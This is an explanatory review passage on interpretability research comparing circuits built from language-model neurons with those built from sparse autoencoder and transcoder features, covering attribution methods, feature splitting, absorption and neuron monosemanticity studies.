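A graph of the model's own neurons has no reconstruction errors to interrupt tracing. It also needs no dictionary, which can take thousands of GPU hours to train. Researchers can compute the same total effects, edge weights and influence scores for neurons as for features, so features are worth using only if they give smaller or clearer circuits. Until 2025, the evidence suggested that they gave both. Newer comparisons find a much smaller gap between features and neurons, partly because the early ones used neurons in ways that made them look worse than they are.

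### The early case for features

Marks and colleagues ran their method on Pythia-70M with SAE features as nodes and again with neurons. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes retained most of the model's performance when everything else was ablated, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to retain half. Removing the behaviour required ablating a few feature nodes or hundreds of neurons.

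Neurons also did worse in the experiment with the classifier that confused gender with profession. Removing the features that contributed most to predicting gender raised the classifier's accuracy on professions to 88.5%. Removing neurons instead raised it only to 75.5%, and 73.2% of the answers still matched the person's gender.

Marks and colleagues warn that comparing the circuit sizes isn't fair, because their feature circuits include SAE error nodes. Vectors in Pythia-70M have 512 numbers, so a single error node can carry as much information as 512 of their neurons.

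Their definition of a neuron, given only in a footnote, also matters. They use the word for any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, whereas most researchers mean only the hidden units inside the MLP.

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons selected by an activation threshold. For a given number of active units, the neurons were worse at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated this on Gemma 3 4B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and got the same result. When they kept only the most active neurons, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output.

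*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* objects that this test still doesn't apply the same attribution method to neurons as to features, which would be the obvious comparison. A threshold on activation keeps the most active neurons, which may not be the ones that matter for the output. In Ameisen and colleagues' own tests, influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than activation did.

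### Counting the right neurons

A hidden neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. That vector generally has nonzero entries in nearly every coordinate, so a circuit made of output coordinates would need hundreds of nodes to preserve one hidden neuron's contribution, and each node would also include contributions from all the other neurons in the layer. No nonlinear function acts on these coordinates one at a time, so training puts little pressure on the model to align a concept with a single output coordinate.

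*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kinds of agreement sentence as Marks and colleagues. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller still, as long as both the features and the neurons were chosen with integrated gradients.

A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. Like an attribution graph, it treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. It also simplifies the MLP, which in most recent models is "gated", meaning that each neuron multiplies two numbers:

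$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are dot products of the MLP's input with two different weight vectors. In Llama, $\sigma(g_i)$ is $g_i$ times a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as a constant too. Suppose the factor is 1, $g_i$ is 2 and $u_i$ is 3, so the activation is 6. Multiplying $g_i$ and $u_i$ each by the slope of the activation with respect to it gives two contributions of 6, which add up to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both so that they sum to 6. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients in the study.

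With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons scored nearly perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness. The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so the simplifications affected only which neurons they chose. The tie with SAEs is less decisive for two reasons. The nodes were all MLP neurons, so the circuits don't cover what the attention heads do. The SAEs also had only 8 times as many features as input dimensions, compared with 64 times for Marks and colleagues, so a larger dictionary might have done better.

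The study also found that choosing edges by the source neuron's direct effect on the target gave more faithful circuits than choosing them by the total effect. Even so, it took about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

A circuit of 200 neurons can still be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the expected way. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50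 such questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, but the researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions made sense. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need grouping as features do.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and features give similar circuits, it may be because many of the features are neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the weights of the features with those of the neurons.

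The first difficulty is that a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector and a negative one subtracts it, so the two usually promote different words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Combining the two could easily make a neuron appear to have two unrelated meanings.

They also needed the equivalent of an encoder vector. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the direction in which the input changes the activation fastest is roughly

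$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \approx g_i\,w_u + u_i\,w_g,$$

where $w_g$ and $w_u$ are the weight vectors that produce $g_i$ and $u_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are of similar size, this points along $w_u + w_g$ for positive activations and $w_u - w_g$ for negative ones. Each half of a neuron thus has one input direction and one output direction, just like a transcoder feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They looked for such features in 13 open transcoders. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. In the last third of the layers, neuron features accounted for at least 40% of the nodes in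 attribution graphs for every transcoder but one. They were much less common in early layers.

The other features seem less firmly tied to the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features in one had no close match in the other. In a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 22,000 reappeared, and nearly half of these were neuron features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 halves. Making the dictionary 32 times larger had only slightly more than doubled the number of features that reappeared.

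They then compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, the matrices of slopes that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. The remaining features may help reproduce the MLP's output without responding to input changes as the MLP does. This supports the earlier worry that a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation, although the test covers only very small changes.

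Neurons also improved as a replacement for the full MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was still higher. However, the training loss for the map included the difference in predictions, which was also the measure used for the comparison. The 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others found that transcoders can benefit from similar training.

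The comparisons so far differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What counts as a neuron | How it chose neurons | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One coordinate of an output or residual stream vector | Integrated gradients | Far fewer nodes with features |
| Ameisen and colleagues | A hidden unit of the MLP | Activation above a threshold | Transcoders match the model better |
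| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | A hidden unit of the MLP | RelP | Circuits about equally small and faithful |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | One sign of a hidden unit | Highest activations, with a trained correction | Neurons better on predictions, worse on reconstruction |

Only the third study varies the definition of a neuron and the attribution method separately, so it is the most useful for explaining why the early results were so one-sided.

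### What transcoders still do better

The same work by Shabalin and Piotrowski contains some of the best evidence for keeping learned features. They looked for units that represent particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. But the result depends heavily on the type of transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder found the right phrase in only 2.6% of cases, and one trained to work at several dictionary sizes found it in 21.7%.

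Another example is a prompt that asks the model to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons that each respond to several things, and none is specific to red. The transcoder, which combines two to four neurons at a time, does have features for red. For someone reading a graph, one node labelled "red" is better than three ambiguous ones. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

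Neuron graphs can also score worse on the usual measures. The transcoders Google released for Gemma had higher replacement scores than neurons when both had 10 to 100 active units per token in each layer. A graph that kept every neuron would have a perfect replacement score but would be far too large to read.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also haven't shown that all the features without a matching neuron are accidents of training. They mention that another common type of transcoder has a substantial number of such features that reappear in a second training run, but they didn't investigate what these features represent.

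### Feature splitting and absorption

The size of a feature circuit also depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In an invented example, a neuron for professions adds 0.6 to the metric on each of eight sentences that mention different professions, so its average effect is 0.6. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each profession, each feature adds 0.6 on one sentence and nothing on the others, for an average of 0.075. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the neuron but remove all eight features. A threshold of 0.05 would keep all eight, so the circuit would use eight nodes instead of one for the same step.

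On a single prompt, both versions need only one node, and "accountant" is a more informative label than "profession". Splitting is therefore a bigger problem for circuits that cover whole tasks than for attribution graphs. It can still enlarge the graph for a single prompt if several overlapping features are active at once, like the three features for "digital" that Ameisen and colleagues had to group by hand.

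Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for plural nouns and another for the word "teachers". The "teachers" feature can include the information that the word is plural, and the sparsity penalty then favours leaving the plural feature off. The plural feature is therefore inactive on "The teachers", so setting it to zero has no effect. A reader might conclude that the model handles "teachers" differently from other plurals when it doesn't. A neuron circuit avoids this problem because its units come from the model, but those units may be broader than the reader would like.

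*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives feature splitting and absorption as reasons to prefer neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are also sympathetic to neurons, didn't see either problem in their transcoders unless they changed the training, so these problems may vary between dictionaries.

### When a neuron has one meaning

Cammarata makes the boldest case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

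On this view, many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also reinterprets the vision neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the essay attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share.

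Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. This is a real difficulty because a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things after seeing them. *Media Monitor* also quotes two sceptics, Chris Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton says that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

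A stricter test is whether a description predicts something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison passages were random text, which is seldom related to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

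One can also judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution to the output even though the prompts are unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

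This suits the way circuits work. In a graph for the Gospel prompt, the edge from this neuron to the logit of "John" is easy to understand, and the edges into it show why it was active on that prompt. A label based only on the texts that activate the neuron would be confusing. But because the test says "at once", a neuron could pass it even with unrelated causes on different prompts. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until they change a large number of its neurons. Most of those neurons stand for concepts connected with the fact, so the graph won't be small, though it may be readable.

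### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons are already sparse. Their model is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that the router chose, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, one expert processes every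 token, and they left it intact. Counting its neurons as well, the share they kept was about 18%.

Only a few hundred transcoder features are active per token, far fewer than 286,000 neurons, but they leave a good part of the MLP outputs to error nodes. The figure of 286,000 doesn't contradict the circuits of about 200 neurons. A model needs the larger number to predict text in general, whereas a circuit only has to preserve one behaviour, with the other neurons held at their averages. The larger number does suggest that explaining everything a large model does on one token would take far more neurons than anyone could read, even if every one had a clear meaning.

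The case for neurons applies mainly to the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy experiment that made superposition well known fits this distinction, since it compressed features into a vector that, like the residual stream, had no nonlinear function acting on its coordinates.

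If Linsefors is right, hidden neurons could replace transcoder features in many attribution graphs, and transcoders would be most useful for early layers and for narrow concepts such as particular phrases. The residual stream has no hidden neurons, so Marks-style circuits that include it, and the method Kamath and colleagues use to explain attention, would still need SAEs or some other learned way to divide it up.
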